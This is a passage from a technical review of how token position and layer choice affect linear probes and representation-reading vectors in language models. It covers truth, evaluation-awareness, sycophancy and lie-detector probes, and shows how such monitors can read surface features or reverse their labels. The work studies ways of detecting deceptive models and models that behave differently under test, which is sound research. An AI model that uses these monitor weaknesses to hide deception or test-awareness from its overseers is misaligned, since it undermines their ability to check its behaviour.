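The evidence for reading at the concept token is clearest in the 13-billion-parameter model. A misleading prompt lowers its accuracy by 11.9 points at the last token but by only 0.6 points at "truth". The utility results are similar, with the three models losing 0.5 to 1.9 points at "happiness" and 5.9 to 11.4 at the last token. Zou and colleagues conclude that reading at concept tokens "can lead to greater robustness".

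Across all the models and datasets, models lost fewer points at concept tokens than at the last token in 18 of 21 comparisons. All three exceptions came from the largest model, which has 70 billion parameters. On TruthfulQA, it lost 11.9 points at the concept token "ness" and 6.2 at the last token. On the harder ARC questions, it lost 20.6 points at "ness" and 17.4 at the last token.

A small loss under misleading prompts isn't always a good sign, either, because a vector that picked up nothing would lose nothing. The 7-billion-parameter model loses almost nothing at "ness", but it starts ten points lower there than at the last token.

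The most accurate token position depends on the prompt type, model and dataset. On normal prompts, the last token is the most accurate in six of the nine combinations of model and dataset. On misleading prompts, a concept token is always the most accurate, but the best fragment varies. It is "ful" for all three models on ARC and for the smallest model on TruthfulQA, and "truth" for the two larger models on TruthfulQA. For the 13-billion-parameter model, normal-prompt accuracy on TruthfulQA ranges from 44.1% to 56.8% across the fragments of a single word. That 12.7-point range is much wider than the 4.6-point gap between the best and worst stimulus sets for the same model.

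The token position can determine whether LAT is more accurate than asking the model directly. When Zou and colleagues asked the 13-billion-parameter model to rate each answer's truthfulness in words, it was 50.3% accurate on normal prompts and 39.5% on misleading ones. LAT is slightly less accurate than this at the last token, but at the token "truth" it is more accurate by 6.5 points on normal prompts and 16.7 points on misleading ones.

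A misleading user may affect readings at "truth" less than readings at "is" because of what the model is about to produce. At "is" it is about to give a rating, to which the user's suggestion is directly relevant, while at "truth" it is only about to complete a word. The suggestion can influence both positions if the LAT prompts follow the same order as the misleading prompts printed for the verbal ratings, where it comes before the text that the model has to judge. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it on these prompts, and it doesn't explain why the largest model does so badly at "ness".

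The published token positions don't seem to match the printed templates. The ARC template that Zou and colleagues print doesn't contain the word "truthfulness". Their TruthfulQA template ends with "truthfulness in the answer is", which puts "ness" fifth from the end, not sixth as published, if each of the last four words is one token. The prompts behind these numbers probably differed from the printed ones. Anyone who combined the printed template with the published positions would read the wrong tokens, and at this model size neighbouring fragments differ by about six points.

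### Reading at the exact answer

In all of these tests, the text ends soon after the template names the concept. Chat models usually write longer replies, and the last token may have little to do with the answer. For example, if a reply names the capital of Connecticut and then praises the city, its last token is part of the praise.

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, compared token positions in replies of this kind. They had four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters write free-form answers to questions from ten datasets, labelled each reply as correct or wrong, and trained linear probes to predict the label. They define the exact answer tokens as those that, if changed, would alter whether the answer is correct, whatever text follows. In the Connecticut example, these are the tokens of "Hartford". They found these tokens by giving an instruction-tuned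 model a few worked examples.

They chose the layer separately for each position, using a validation set, so no position is disadvantaged by a layer chosen for another. The table shows the AUROC on three of the datasets: trivia questions, pronoun puzzles built around gender stereotypes (Winobias) and maths problems.

| Position | Mistral-7b: trivia | Winobias | Maths | Llama 3-8b: trivia | Winobias | Maths |
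|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of the question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Last token of the reply | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Second-to-last token | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

The exact-answer position scores best in every column. Its lead over the next-best position ranges from 0.02, for Llama on trivia, to 0.18, for Mistral on maths. The figures come from the last token of the exact answer, which did better than the answer's first token and the token just before the answer, and about as well as the token just after it. Picking the best of those four could explain some of the smaller leads, but is unlikely to explain the largest.

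The row for the end of the question shows that a probe can score well without detecting whether a particular answer is correct. At that point the model hasn't produced any of its answer, so the activation is the same whether the answer turns out right or wrong. Yet on trivia questions, Mistral's probe did better there than at either of the last two tokens of the reply. Orgad and colleagues suggest that the activation reflects the model's general ability to answer the question. That helps predict errors, since some questions are harder than others, but it can't distinguish a right answer from a wrong one to the same question. A researcher comparing only the first three positions in the table would have picked this one for Mistral on trivia and might have thought the probe detected whether the answer was true.

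These results are only weak evidence about whether LAT reads in the right place, because the two papers use "last token" for positions with different roles. LAT's last token is at the end of a template that prompts the model for a judgement, while Orgad and colleagues' is at the end of the text the model generated. Orgad and colleagues also train their probes on labels at each position, whereas LAT uses unlabelled differences.

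Locating the exact answer requires a second model, which can make mistakes, and a question with a clear right answer. Orgad and colleagues leave open-ended tasks for future research. Probing at this better position also did not yield a general truth direction. When they trained a probe on one dataset at the best token and layer and tested it on another, it rarely beat a method that used only the model's output scores for the answer tokens, even though they counted a reversed AUROC as a success. Transfer was better between tasks that need similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions.

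Other work has since adopted the exact answer position. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) used it in *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* for 12 models of 1 to 70 billion parameters, relying on Orgad and colleagues' result without comparing positions again. They report that their findings held with other token choices. The evidence for the ranking of positions therefore still comes mainly from models of 7 to 8 billion parameters.

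Luo and colleagues asked what information a probe at the exact answer uses. For a question about the capital of South Carolina, they blocked the flow of information from the key question words, such as "South Carolina" and "capital", to later tokens, at every layer up to the one where the probe reads. They call predictions that changed question-anchored and those that did not answer-anchored. The two groups differ under blocking by definition, so the next test is more informative. When they removed the question and ran the model on the answer alone, the probe's predictions changed substantially for the question-anchored group and hardly at all for the answer-anchored group.

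One position can thus carry two kinds of evidence. A question-anchored reading depends on whether the answer fits the question, while an answer-anchored reading persists without the question, so it can depend on the answer's wording alone. Luo and colleagues found that answer-anchored readings were more common for obscure subjects, where the models were less accurate. A monitor that reads at the exact answer may therefore rely on the answer's wording when errors are most likely.

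### When the usual position reads nothing

A token position that works for several models can fail for another. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) encountered this in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* while looking for a direction that separates test prompts from ordinary use. Such a direction matters because a model that behaves differently under test would make safety evaluations unreliable.

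The researchers built the direction from 16 pairs of prompts, such as "You are talking to a real user:" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator:". They subtracted the last-token activations within each pair, averaged the differences and scaled the result to unit length. They then tested the direction on 100 prompts from MASK, an honesty benchmark, and 100 real user prompts from the WildChat dataset, drawing a fresh sample ten times. They did this for six open-weight models with 7 to 49 billion parameters.

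Each model exceeded an AUROC of 0.7 at its best layer, while random directions stayed near 0.5. Nemotron3-49B, the largest model, looks different from the rest, with an AUROC of about 0.8 in the earliest layers that then settles near chance. If the first few layers had been excluded in advance, only five of the six models would have exceeded 0.7.

For this model, Heidari and colleagues also report a mean over all the prompt's tokens. They write in the main text that the middle layers separate evaluation from deployment with this mean too. The appendix gives an AUROC of about 0.3, so the separation is reversed. When they set the decision threshold using maths problems and TruthfulQA, the orientation that suited those benchmarks was wrong for MASK. They conclude that the separation is real but its sign depends on the benchmark.

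The reversal is a serious problem for a reading vector, because a direction that tracked being tested should have the same sign on every test. It suggests that the mean is picking up something else. Heidari and colleagues acknowledge that their prompt sets differ in topic, style and length, and a mean is especially sensitive to such differences because every word contributes to it. They also suggest that this model's training may have spread the signal more thinly across tokens, and they leave a systematic comparison of positions to future work.

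The early-layer result is also somewhat suspect. Heidari and colleagues read the last token after applying the chat template, which normally ends every prompt with the same formatting. Any difference at that token must therefore come from earlier in the prompt, and the first few layers can do little more than pass along shallow features. Heidari and colleagues say it is unclear why the signal stays in the early layers.

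They describe the extra measurement openly, and their claim about all six models doesn't depend on it. But they used the mean on the prompts only for the model where the last token had given a disappointing result, which is the kind of data-dependent choice that Gelman and Loken describe. If the mean had given 0.7 instead of 0.3, it would have seemed to rescue the hypothesis. They didn't do this for the other five models, so we can't tell from these results whether those models' means would also have reversed.

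Heidari and colleagues also found that the direction's scores hardly predicted whether a model would mention being tested, as graded by an AI judge. The rank correlation was below 0.19 in absolute value at every layer. Token position does not explain this result. When they read at the last token of the reply instead of the last token of the prompt, the link was still no stronger than for a random direction.

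### Taking the best of several positions

A researcher can also try several positions for every model and report the highest score. Bianco and Shiller (2026) did this in *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, a study of how Gemma-2-9B-it represents pain and pleasure. They prompted the model to pick 1, 2 or 3 to earn points and told it that one choice would also bring a feeling of pain or pleasure, with its intensity given as a number from 1 to 10 or a label such as "mild" or "excruciating".

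Bianco and Shiller trained linear probes on the first 16 of the model's 42 layers. They used the residual stream before and after each layer, and the outputs of the layer's attention (which moves information between tokens) and MLP (which processes each token separately). Probes that distinguished pain from pleasure had a perfect score of 1.00 at the last token from the first layers on, so trying other positions couldn't improve it. Predicting the numerical intensity was harder, and the token position affected the results. The table compares $R^2$, the share of the variation in intensity that the probe accounts for, at the best layer for the last token and at the best combination of layer and position among the last five tokens.

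| Where the probe reads | Pain: last token | Pain: best of five | Pleasure: last token | Pleasure: best of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, before the layer | 0.652 | 0.701 | 0.641 | 0.813 |
| Residual stream, after the layer | 0.652 | 0.711 | 0.641 | 0.813 |
| Attention output | 0.800 | 0.814 | 0.825 | 0.870 |
| MLP output | 0.696 | 0.743 | 0.808 | 0.847 |

Every score rises when the search covers all five token positions instead of only the last. No score could have fallen, because the 80 combinations of layer and position include the 16 at the last token. The increase for pleasure, from 0.641 to 0.813, is large enough that some of it may well come from reading at a better position. The increase for pain, from 0.800 to 0.814, could easily be due to chance in a larger search.

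The data make chance improvements likely. Bianco and Shiller fitted and scored the probes on the same prompts, and they say they make no claim about new ones. The prompts include only ten numbered intensities for each feeling, while a probe has thousands of weights, constrained only by a penalty on large ones. The verbal labels provide even less data. Every rank correlation that the two tables report for them is a value that eight distinct items can produce, which is consistent with one prompt for each of the eight labels.

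Bianco and Shiller found that the direction from pain to pleasure correlated most strongly with the model's preference for "2" or "3" one token before the end. The correlation there reached about 0.985, compared with 0.687 to 0.861 at the last token. They suggest that the representation most closely tied to the decision may occur just before the final token. The best position was the same in all four rows, which supports this suggestion, but the rows aren't independent. The residual stream before layer 13 is by definition the residual stream after layer 12, so the first two rows largely repeat the same measurement, and the attention and MLP outputs feed into that stream.

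Publishing all 80 scores for each row would help show whether the second-to-last token is really better or the search just found a lucky combination. If it is better, it should outscore the last token at most neighbouring layers, not only at the layer the search picked.

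## How the result changes with the layer

A search over layers usually compares only each layer's score on the target concept. Two layers can have the same score but give directions that classify new statements differently. Poulis and colleagues found a clear example in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where a probe trained on simple facts separates true from false almost perfectly from layer 4 of 32 onwards.

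### Equal accuracy, opposite answers

Poulis and colleagues trained a probe at each layer on F0, a set of plain statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", and tested it at the same layer on all the other tasks, including F1, which has the same kind of statement with "not" added. At layers 4 to 10, the F0 probe's AUROC on F1 is close to 0, so it ranks nearly every false negated statement above nearly every true one, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". This reversal disappears in the middle layers, and at layer 25 the F0 probe works well on F1.

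A researcher who tested only plain facts would see a line near 1 from layer 4 onwards and have no reason to prefer layer 25 to layer 7. If the researcher chose between them using 25 labelled facts, as Zou and colleagues did for TruthfulQA, noise or a tie-breaking rule would determine the choice. The resulting vector might fail on sentences containing "not".

Poulis and colleagues conclude that early probes may capture surface features, such as sentence polarity (whether a statement is affirmative or negated), instead of truth. Polarity alone can't explain the result, because every F0 statement is affirmative and would get the same score. A better candidate is whether the city and the country belong together. They match in F0 when the statement is true and in F1 when it is false, so a direction for matching would score near 1 on F0 and near 0 on F1. Poulis and colleagues did not test this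 explanation, but it requires only an association between names, which early layers could plausibly supply.

### A direction that flips and one that does not

The same failure had puzzled earlier researchers, whose probes worked on affirmative statements and broke on negated ones. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained it by splitting the truth signal in two. They used the instruction-tuned LLaMA3-8B, a close predecessor of the model that Poulis and colleagues studied, and true and false statements on six topics, including city locations, chemical symbols and Spanish vocabulary. Each topic also had a negated version. They read the last token at layer 12 and approximated each activation as

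$$\hat a = \mu + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P$$

Here $\mu$ is the average activation for that set of statements, $\tau$ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and $p$ is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general truth direction $t_G$ always points from false to true. The polarity-sensitive direction $t_P$ points from false to true for affirmative statements, but the reverse for negated ones because $p$ is −1. Bürger and colleagues found both vectors by least squares, which minimizes the total squared error of the approximation.

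They then left one topic out of the training data at a time and tested on it. The AUROC along $t_G$ was close to 1 for both affirmative and negated statements. Along $t_P$, it was close to 1 for affirmative statements but close to 0 for negated ones.

A probe trained only on affirmative statements can't tell the two directions apart. With $p = 1$, true and false statements differ by $2(t_G + t_P)$, so a probe that takes the difference of averages points along $t_G + t_P$. Negated statements differ by $2(t_G - t_P)$. When the probe scores them, the gap between true and false is

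$$(t_G + t_P)^\top\, 2(t_G - t_P) = 2\big(\|t_G\|^2 - \|t_P\|^2\big)$$

The sign of the gap depends only on which vector is longer. If $t_G$ is longer, the probe also works on negated statements. If $t_P$ is longer, it swaps true and false on them, and if the two vectors have the same length, it can't tell true negated statements from false ones.

The table shows an example with invented numbers for two layers. At the early layer, $t_G = (1, 0)$ and $t_P = (0, 2)$, so the probe is $(1, 2)$. At the late layer, $t_G = (2, 0)$ and $t_P = (0, 1)$, so the probe is $(2, 1)$.

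| Statement | Early activation | Early score | Late activation | Late score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, affirmative | (1, 2) | 5 | (2, 1) | 5 |
| False, affirmative | (−1, −2) | −5 | (−2, −1) | −5 |
| True, negated | (1, −2) | −3 | (2, −1) | 3 |
| False, negated | (−1, 2) | 3 | (−2, 1) | −3 |

The two probes give the same scores to affirmative statements and opposite scores to negated ones.

Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the truth-related variance (the variation in activations that goes with whether a statement is true) each direction explains at each layer of a real model. At layer 7, the polarity-sensitive direction explains about 0.38 and the general one about 0.1. At layer 12, each explains about 0.33. By layer 16, the general direction explains more and the polarity-sensitive direction's share is shrinking.

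If these shares are roughly proportional to the squared lengths, the formula predicts reversed scores at layer 7, chance near layer 12 and correct scores after that. This agrees with the results in both papers. Poulis and colleagues saw the reversal at layers 4 to 10 and found that it disappeared in the middle layers. Bürger and colleagues, reading at layer 12, found that the affirmative-only direction neither separated negated statements well nor cleanly reversed their scores. The match is only approximate, since both papers fitted these probes by training a classifier instead of subtracting averages, and they used different versions of the model.

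### Is the two-dimensional subspace a product of one layer?

Bürger and colleagues call the plane spanned by $t_G$ and $t_P$ universal. They found a similar one in five other models: Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-27B, LLaMA2-13B, Mistral-7B and the base version of LLaMA3-8B. They report that two dimensions are still enough for statements joined by "and" or "or" and for statements in German.

Poulis and colleagues disagree, because in their measurements the two directions have equal weight only around layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues analysed, and the polarity-sensitive direction fades soon after that. They therefore interpret the two-dimensional subspace as a transitional stage in the model's processing rather than a universal property of how models represent truth.

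Bürger and colleagues chose layer 12 because the variance between true and false activations, relative to the variance within each group, is largest there. The same subspace also appears in other models, but that doesn't answer the objection, because a criterion that selects the same stage of processing in every model would lead to the same subspace each time.

Much of the original paper still holds despite this objection. Poulis and colleagues explain their own reversal with its account of why affirmative-only probes fail. At layer 12, $t_G$ separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98 across affirmative and negated statements together, and a lie detector built on the split was 94% accurate on lies that models told in more realistic scenarios. None of this depends on $t_P$ being present at every layer. The claim that a model's representation of truth has two dimensions in general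 is weaker, since someone reading at layer 25 may need only one.

Poulis and colleagues' evidence is also narrow, because they report the shares for only one model, with 8 billion parameters, and their factual statements are all about the locations of cities. The two shares add up to about 0.48 at layer 7 and 0.66 at layer 12, so unless the directions overlap, about half of the truth-related variance at layer 7 and a third at layer 12 lies outside both. Measuring the shares at every layer of the other five models would largely settle the dispute. If $t_P$ fades after the middle layers in all of them, the transition reading is right, and the recurrence of this pattern across models would be evidence that the transition is universal.

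Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, instead attribute probes' failure on negation to the lack of a consistent truth direction in weaker models. They trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements, tested them on negated statements about the same six topics, and counted a topic as a success if the AUROC exceeded 0.5. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B, but succeeded on four in both Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, and on five in Llama-3.1-70B. They succeeded on all six only in the instruction-tuned 70B model.

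The trend is suggestive, but Bao and colleagues read each model at a single layer, chosen with the same variance ratio. They used layer 12 for Llama-3.1-8B and layer 13 for its instruction-tuned version. In this model, those layers are close to the point where the two directions have equal weight, so reading a slightly different layer could turn a failure into a success. They count layers from zero, so the same layer number in two papers can refer to neighbouring layers. For Llama-2-7B, the ratio had a clear peak only for Spanish vocabulary, which suggests that the chosen layer may be too early for the other topics. A more capable model might also complete the transition at an earlier layer. Reading each model at all its layers would show whether weaker models lack the general direction or only develop it at later layers.

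When Bao and colleagues replaced Llama-3.1-8B's weights with random ones and trained the same probes at layer 12, the AUROC on a set of statements about animals fell from 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.58. The probes therefore rely on something the model learned in training. But a probe that detected only whether two names belong together would also do worse with random weights, because the model wouldn't have learned which names go together.

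### Facts become readable before sums

The best layer also depends on what the statement is about. In Poulis and colleagues' main model, probes on F0 to F3 reach almost perfect AUROC in the early to middle layers, while probes on arithmetic and on counting over longer lists (F4 and F5) peak much later. The A1 probe, for equations with one operation, has an AUROC of only about 0.65 at layer 12 but does well at layer 25, where it also transfers to facts about cities.

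Poulis and colleagues explain the gap by what each task requires. The model has to recall a fact to check a city's location, but it has to calculate to check a sum, and they cite other research that places this calculation in the middle and late layers. F3 is an exception that supports the explanation, because it doesn't require real counting and follows the same early pattern as the plain facts. When they lengthened the list from two cities to three, the probe's best AUROC dropped from about 1.0 to roughly 0.8, and adding a fourth and fifth city made little further difference. Their harder statements are also longer, so they can't rule out an effect of length.

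Reading the model at layer 12 would suggest that it represents the truth of facts but barely that of sums. The same experiment at layer 25 would show that it represents both, at least for single operations. Layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues found best for facts, is therefore a poor place to look for a truth direction that also covers arithmetic.

Poulis and colleagues computed the variance ratio for all nine tasks and found that it peaks at different layers for different tasks, so no single layer is best for all of them.

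A layer that suits a probe may not suit LAT, because a probe can work even where the truth direction accounts for little of the variance in activations. At layer 25, the truth direction accounts for 17% of the variance for F0 and 29% for F2, but only 1% for A1, even though the A1 probe works there. Another direction, at right angles to the truth direction, accounts for 33% of the A1 variance. A probe is trained with labels, so it can find a direction that accounts for only 1% of the variance. LAT finds the direction of greatest variance among differences between stimuli, so on sums it could easily return a different direction, depending on how much of the other variance the pairing cancels.

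Directions from different layers can be compared because every layer adds to the same running total. For F0 to F3, probes from the early layers point in different directions, and after a sharp change in the middle layers, the late probes resemble one another. Arithmetic, F4 and F5 converge less. For simple facts, then, the choice between layers 25 and 27 probably matters little, but the choice between layers 7 and 12 matters a great deal.

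### When every layer looks perfect

Differences between layers are even harder to see when the test is easy. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, studied probes that detect gender, race, religion or age in a model's activations. Their test sentences came in pairs that differed only in a marker, such as "man" and "woman" or "young" and "elderly". They scanned every layer of two small, older models, GPT-2 Small and BERT-base, and averaged the activations over all the tokens in a sentence. When every sentence contained a marker, the AUROC was about 1 at every layer. Bianco and Shiller's pain and pleasure probes also had perfect scores from the first layers on, so neither scan helps in choosing a layer to read from.

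To make the task harder, Hai and Li mixed in neutral sentences. In one setting, 30% of the sentences had a marker and the other 70% had none, with a label assigned at random. No probe can do well on the neutral sentences, and this puts a ceiling on the AUROC. Take a random positive sentence and a random negative one. With probability 0.09 both have markers, and with probability 0.42 exactly one does. In either case, an ideal probe puts them in the right order, because it gives neutral sentences a score between the two groups. With probability 0.49 neither has a marker and the order is a coin toss. The highest possible AUROC is therefore

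$$0.09 + 0.42 + \frac{0.49}{2} = 0.755$$

On these mixtures, the layers no longer tied. The last layer was not the best in any of the eight combinations of model and type of bias. The best layer beat it by 0.009 to 0.060 AUROC, with larger gains for BERT than for GPT-2, and was layer 1 or 2 in five of the eight combinations. A gain of 0.060 is substantial because guessing and the ceiling are only 0.255 apart.

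A gain of 0.9 points could be noise. Hai and Li's formula for a score with no signal implies a standard deviation of about 3.3 points for 300 sentences, and their tests show that cross-validation makes it larger. Comparing layers on the same sentences removes some of this noise, but not all of it. No separate selection set is described for the scan, so part of each gain could come from picking the highest of a dozen noisy scores. The consistent pattern across eight combinations is better evidence than the size of any one gain.

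Hai and Li attribute the early peaks to the markers being words, since information about which words a sentence contains is strongest in the early layers. Averaging over tokens also helps, because the activation at "woman" contributes directly to the average. The advice to avoid the last layer and scan the rest is reasonable for this kind of probe, but it offers little guidance for LAT, which reads a single token at the end of the prompt. By layer 1 or 2, the model has had little chance to move information from the rest of the text into that token's activation.

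Early layers do well on marker words, as they did on affirmative facts in the truth results, where the early score was misleading. A high score at layer 2 is expected if the concept consists of a word being present. For concepts such as truth or honesty, the same score is a reason to suspect that the probe has found words that go with the label. Even for bias, Hai and Li caution that detecting demographic markers is evidence about representations, not about harm.

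### Where peaks fall across 617 curves

In *Reading Between the Layers*, Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) looked for patterns across a much wider range of tasks. They trained probes at each layer of 25 models on 13 datasets, which produced 617 curves of score against layer. Each curve covers one combination of model, dataset, probe type and readout. A readout is their term for a way of turning the activations at a layer into one vector. Some readouts use the CLS token, a special token at the start of the text that encoder models such as BERT use as a summary. They divided each model into thirds and recorded which third contained the best layer.

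| Group | Curves | First third | Middle third | Last third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLS token | 244 | 11.1% | 22.1% | 66.8% |
| Last token | 150 | 33.3% | 28.0% | 38.7% |
| Mean over tokens | 144 | 61.1% | 9.7% | 29.2% |
| Sentence-pair readout | 79 | 22.8% | 38.0% | 39.2% |
| Task: classifying one text | 287 | 42.2% | 9.8% | 48.1% |
| Task: classifying a pair | 158 | 13.3% | 30.4% | 56.3% |
| Task: rating similarity | 82 | 13.4% | 40.2% | 46.3% |
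| Task: multiple choice | 90 | 33.3% | 34.4% | 32.2% |

The best layer and the best token position depend on each other. Averaging over tokens works best in the first third of the model, in line with Hai and Li's result, while reading the CLS token works best in the last third. A likely reason is that information from the other tokens takes several layers to reach the CLS token, whereas an average already includes every word. A layer chosen for one readout may therefore be a poor choice for another.

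The last layer is a poor default in this survey. It was the best layer in only 23.5% of 383 curves from encoder models trained mainly to fill in hidden words, and the best layer scored 3.0 points higher than the last on average.

For reading vectors, the most relevant models are the decoder-only ones, which generate text from left to right like the LLaMA family. Only 48 of the 617 curves come from such models, all for multiple-choice tasks on four models of at most half a billion parameters. The median best layer is 54% of the way through the model, and half of the curves peak between 33% and 69%. This is weak evidence for reading in the middle, because the curves are so flat that the location of the peak means little. On average, the best layer beat the last by only 1.6 points, and Batra and colleagues chose the best layer using the evaluation scores themselves, so small random differences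 decide many of the peaks. In the bottom row of the table, the peaks for multiple choice are spread almost evenly over the three thirds of the model, as they would be if they were random. Batra and colleagues interpret the even spread as a sign that these tasks rely on the representation at the end of the text.

The layer at which a curve first comes within one point of its best score is a sturdier measure than the exact peak. In decoder-only models read at the CLS token, all 24 curves reached that level in the first third of the layers. The token's position may explain this. If the CLS token comes first there, as it does in encoders, its activation can't depend on the text after it, so the curve would be flat because the activation contains no information about that text. Of the 24 curves read at the last token, LAT's usual position, 13 reached that level in the first third.

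Batra and colleagues also ran a small check on larger models, including Qwen3.5-4B, a decoder-only model with 4 billion parameters. On six curves from two multiple-choice benchmarks, the best layer beat the last by about 3.8 points on average. That gap is more than twice the one for the smaller decoders, but six curves are too few to show that the choice of layer matters more as models grow. None of the survey's tasks concerns truth, honesty or values. None tests whether a vector that scores well at its peak layer still works when the statements change form, a test that the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct failed.

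## Rules for picking a layer and what each one favours

A layer can separate plain statements perfectly but reverse the labels on negated ones, so the evidence used to rank layers matters. Published studies use at least six rules for picking a layer, and these can lead to very different choices on the same model.

| Rule | What the researcher computes | What it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | How far the model's answer moves after swapping in an activation from another run | Layers whose activations the model still uses to reach its answer |
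| Variance ratio | The gap between true and false activations, relative to the spread within each group | Layers where the concept is a large part of the variation |
| Small labelled set | Accuracy on a few dozen examples of the target concept | Layers that suit those particular examples |
| Cross-validation | AUROC on held-out parts of the training data | Layers that separate the training texts, by whatever feature |
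| Fixed layer | Nothing | Methods that happen to work at that depth |
| Sum over layers | The total of the scores from many layers | Concepts whose vector has the same sign at most depths |

### How the rules work

Activation patching tests which activations the model uses. Marks and Tegmark used it in *The Geometry of Truth* (2024) to find where LLaMA-2 models represent whether a statement is true. The researcher runs the model on a true statement and on a false version of it, each followed by a request for the label TRUE or FALSE. The researcher then repeats the false run, replacing one activation with its counterpart from the true run, and measures how far the answer moves towards TRUE. Doing this for every token and layer shows which activations affect the answer.

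Suppose the statements are "The city of Paris is in France." and "The city of Paris is in Spain." Patching the activation at "Spain" in the first layer with the one at "France" flips the answer, but only because it turns one statement into the other. Patching at the full stop has no effect in the earliest layers, because information about the country hasn't reached it, or in the last layers, because the relevant information has already moved to later tokens. It therefore favours the layers in between. Because patching replaces the whole activation, it can't show that the model uses the reading vector in particular. A signal for whether a city and a country belong together would also pass the test.

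The variance ratio, which Bürger and colleagues used to pick layer 12, needs labels but no training. For each of the $d$ numbers in an activation, the researcher divides the variance between the true and false averages, $B_j$, by the variance within the two groups, $W_j$, and then averages:

$$R(\ell) = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d}\frac{B_j(\ell)}{W_j(\ell)}$$

This ratio scores each entry separately, so it can miss a signal that a probe would find. Suppose one entry equals $n + t$ and another equals $n - t$, where $t$ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and $n$ is noise with a variance of 100. Each entry has a ratio of only 0.01, yet their difference is $2t$, which separates true from false statements perfectly. The ratio therefore suits LAT, which looks for directions of large variance, better than it suits a trained probe.

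The rule also doesn't favour a direction that generalises. In Bürger and colleagues' formula, the average activations for true and false affirmative statements differ by $2(t_G + t_P)$. If the general direction $t_G$ and the polarity-sensitive direction $t_P$ are at right angles, the squared distance is $4(\|t_G\|^2 + \|t_P\|^2)$ for both affirmative and negated statements. A long $t_P$ therefore raises the ratio as much as a long $t_G$ does. This may be why the rule selected layer 12, where both directions are strong.

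The most direct rule is to pick the layer with the highest accuracy on a small labelled set, because this measures performance on the concept itself. But accuracy is coarse on so few examples. With the 25 that Zou and colleagues used for TruthfulQA, it moves in steps of four percentage points, so one question can determine which of two layers is picked.

A researcher can avoid using target labels by choosing the layer on the training data. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, did this for deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and high-stakes situations in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They split the training pairs into five parts, built a vector from four by taking the difference between the two groups' average activations, and scored it on the fifth, repeating this until each part had been scored. They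 then took the earliest layer with the highest AUROC, which was layer 12 for deception, 19 for sycophancy and 20 for high stakes.

The evaluation sets played no part in choosing the layer, so the choice can't inflate the scores on them. But it depends heavily on taking the earliest layer within 0.004 of the maximum AUROC. For deception, the AUROC was at least 0.996 at every layer from 11 to 20, and exactly 1.000 at layers 12 and 13, so taking the latest such layer would have given layer 20 or later. Bajwa and Poesio suggest that the best layer moves later as the behaviour becomes more complex, but that pattern would have disappeared if the latest layer had been used.

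A perfect score on the training data is also weak evidence that a probe will transfer. Both halves of each deception pair contained the same true fact, cut off before its end, and only the system prompt differed. On a separate set of role-play scenarios, where the honest and deceptive replies have different content, the best of the five probes at layer 12 reached an AUROC of only 0.706. Bajwa and Poesio note that they chose the layer using one kind of vector and then tested other kinds at that layer, which mildly favours the first kind.

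Fixing the layer in advance removes the need to search for one. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared LAT, linear probes, differences of averages and other methods at layers 10 and 20 of the 26-layer Gemma-2-2B and layers 20 and 31 of the 42-layer Gemma-2-9B, with 500 concepts per task. No method can gain from a search for its best layer, but one that works best at layer 15 of the smaller model will look worse than it is. A fixed layer also suits some concepts better than others, as the gap between facts and sums in Llama-3.1-8B showed. Because each model is tested at two layers, readers can check whether the ranking of methods depends on depth.

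Adding up the scores from many layers, as Zou and colleagues did with the middle 20 for their lie detector, avoids staking the result on one layer. It reduces noise less than it might seem to. If the noise at each layer has variance $\sigma^2$, and the noise at any two layers has correlation $\rho$, the average over $L$ layers has variance

$$\sigma^2\Big(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{L}\Big)$$

Averaging over 20 layers would reduce the standard deviation by 78% if the layers were independent, but by only 5% if the correlation between them were 0.9. High correlations are likely because neighbouring layers share most of the same running total, the residual stream. Activations also usually grow with depth, so later layers count for more in the average unless the researcher rescales them.

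Summing across the middle 20 layers works best when their vectors agree. In a 32-layer model, these are layers 7 to 26. If LAT vectors reversed on negated statements at the same layers as Poulis and colleagues' probes for plain facts, four of the 20 would subtract from the total. That is probably tolerable, and better than choosing one of those four alone.

### When validation picks layer 4

Choosing a layer without test data can still go badly wrong. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) compared published probes with one of their own on Llama 3.3 70B, which has 80 layers. Like Bajwa and Poesio, they chose the earliest layer with the highest AUROC on held-out training data. This rule picked a layer between 18 and 34 for most probes, but layers 4 and 5 for two probes from Apollo Research.

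The honesty-contrast probe is a classifier trained on true science statements that follow an instruction to be either honest or dishonest. As with Zou and colleagues' role templates, the instruction alone reveals the label. The self-description probe is the difference between the activations at the answers "Yes" and "No" to one question, "Are you being deceptive?" Those are different words, so their activations differ from the earliest layers. In both cases, a probe can do well at an early layer even if that layer represents nothing about lying.

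The same rule picked layer 34 for a third probe, which follows Zou and colleagues' recipe. This probe uses the same science statements as the honesty-contrast probe and differs mainly in two ways: its instruction says "untruthful" instead of "dishonest", and it uses PCA instead of a classifier. The rule is unstable when many layers score close to 1, because differences too small to matter can then move the choice by 30 layers.

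For the two Apollo probes, von Klinski and colleagues set the rule aside. They picked the layer that scored best on a separate set of role-play scenarios, as the probes' original developers had, and got layers 22 and 36. They then ran five evaluations:

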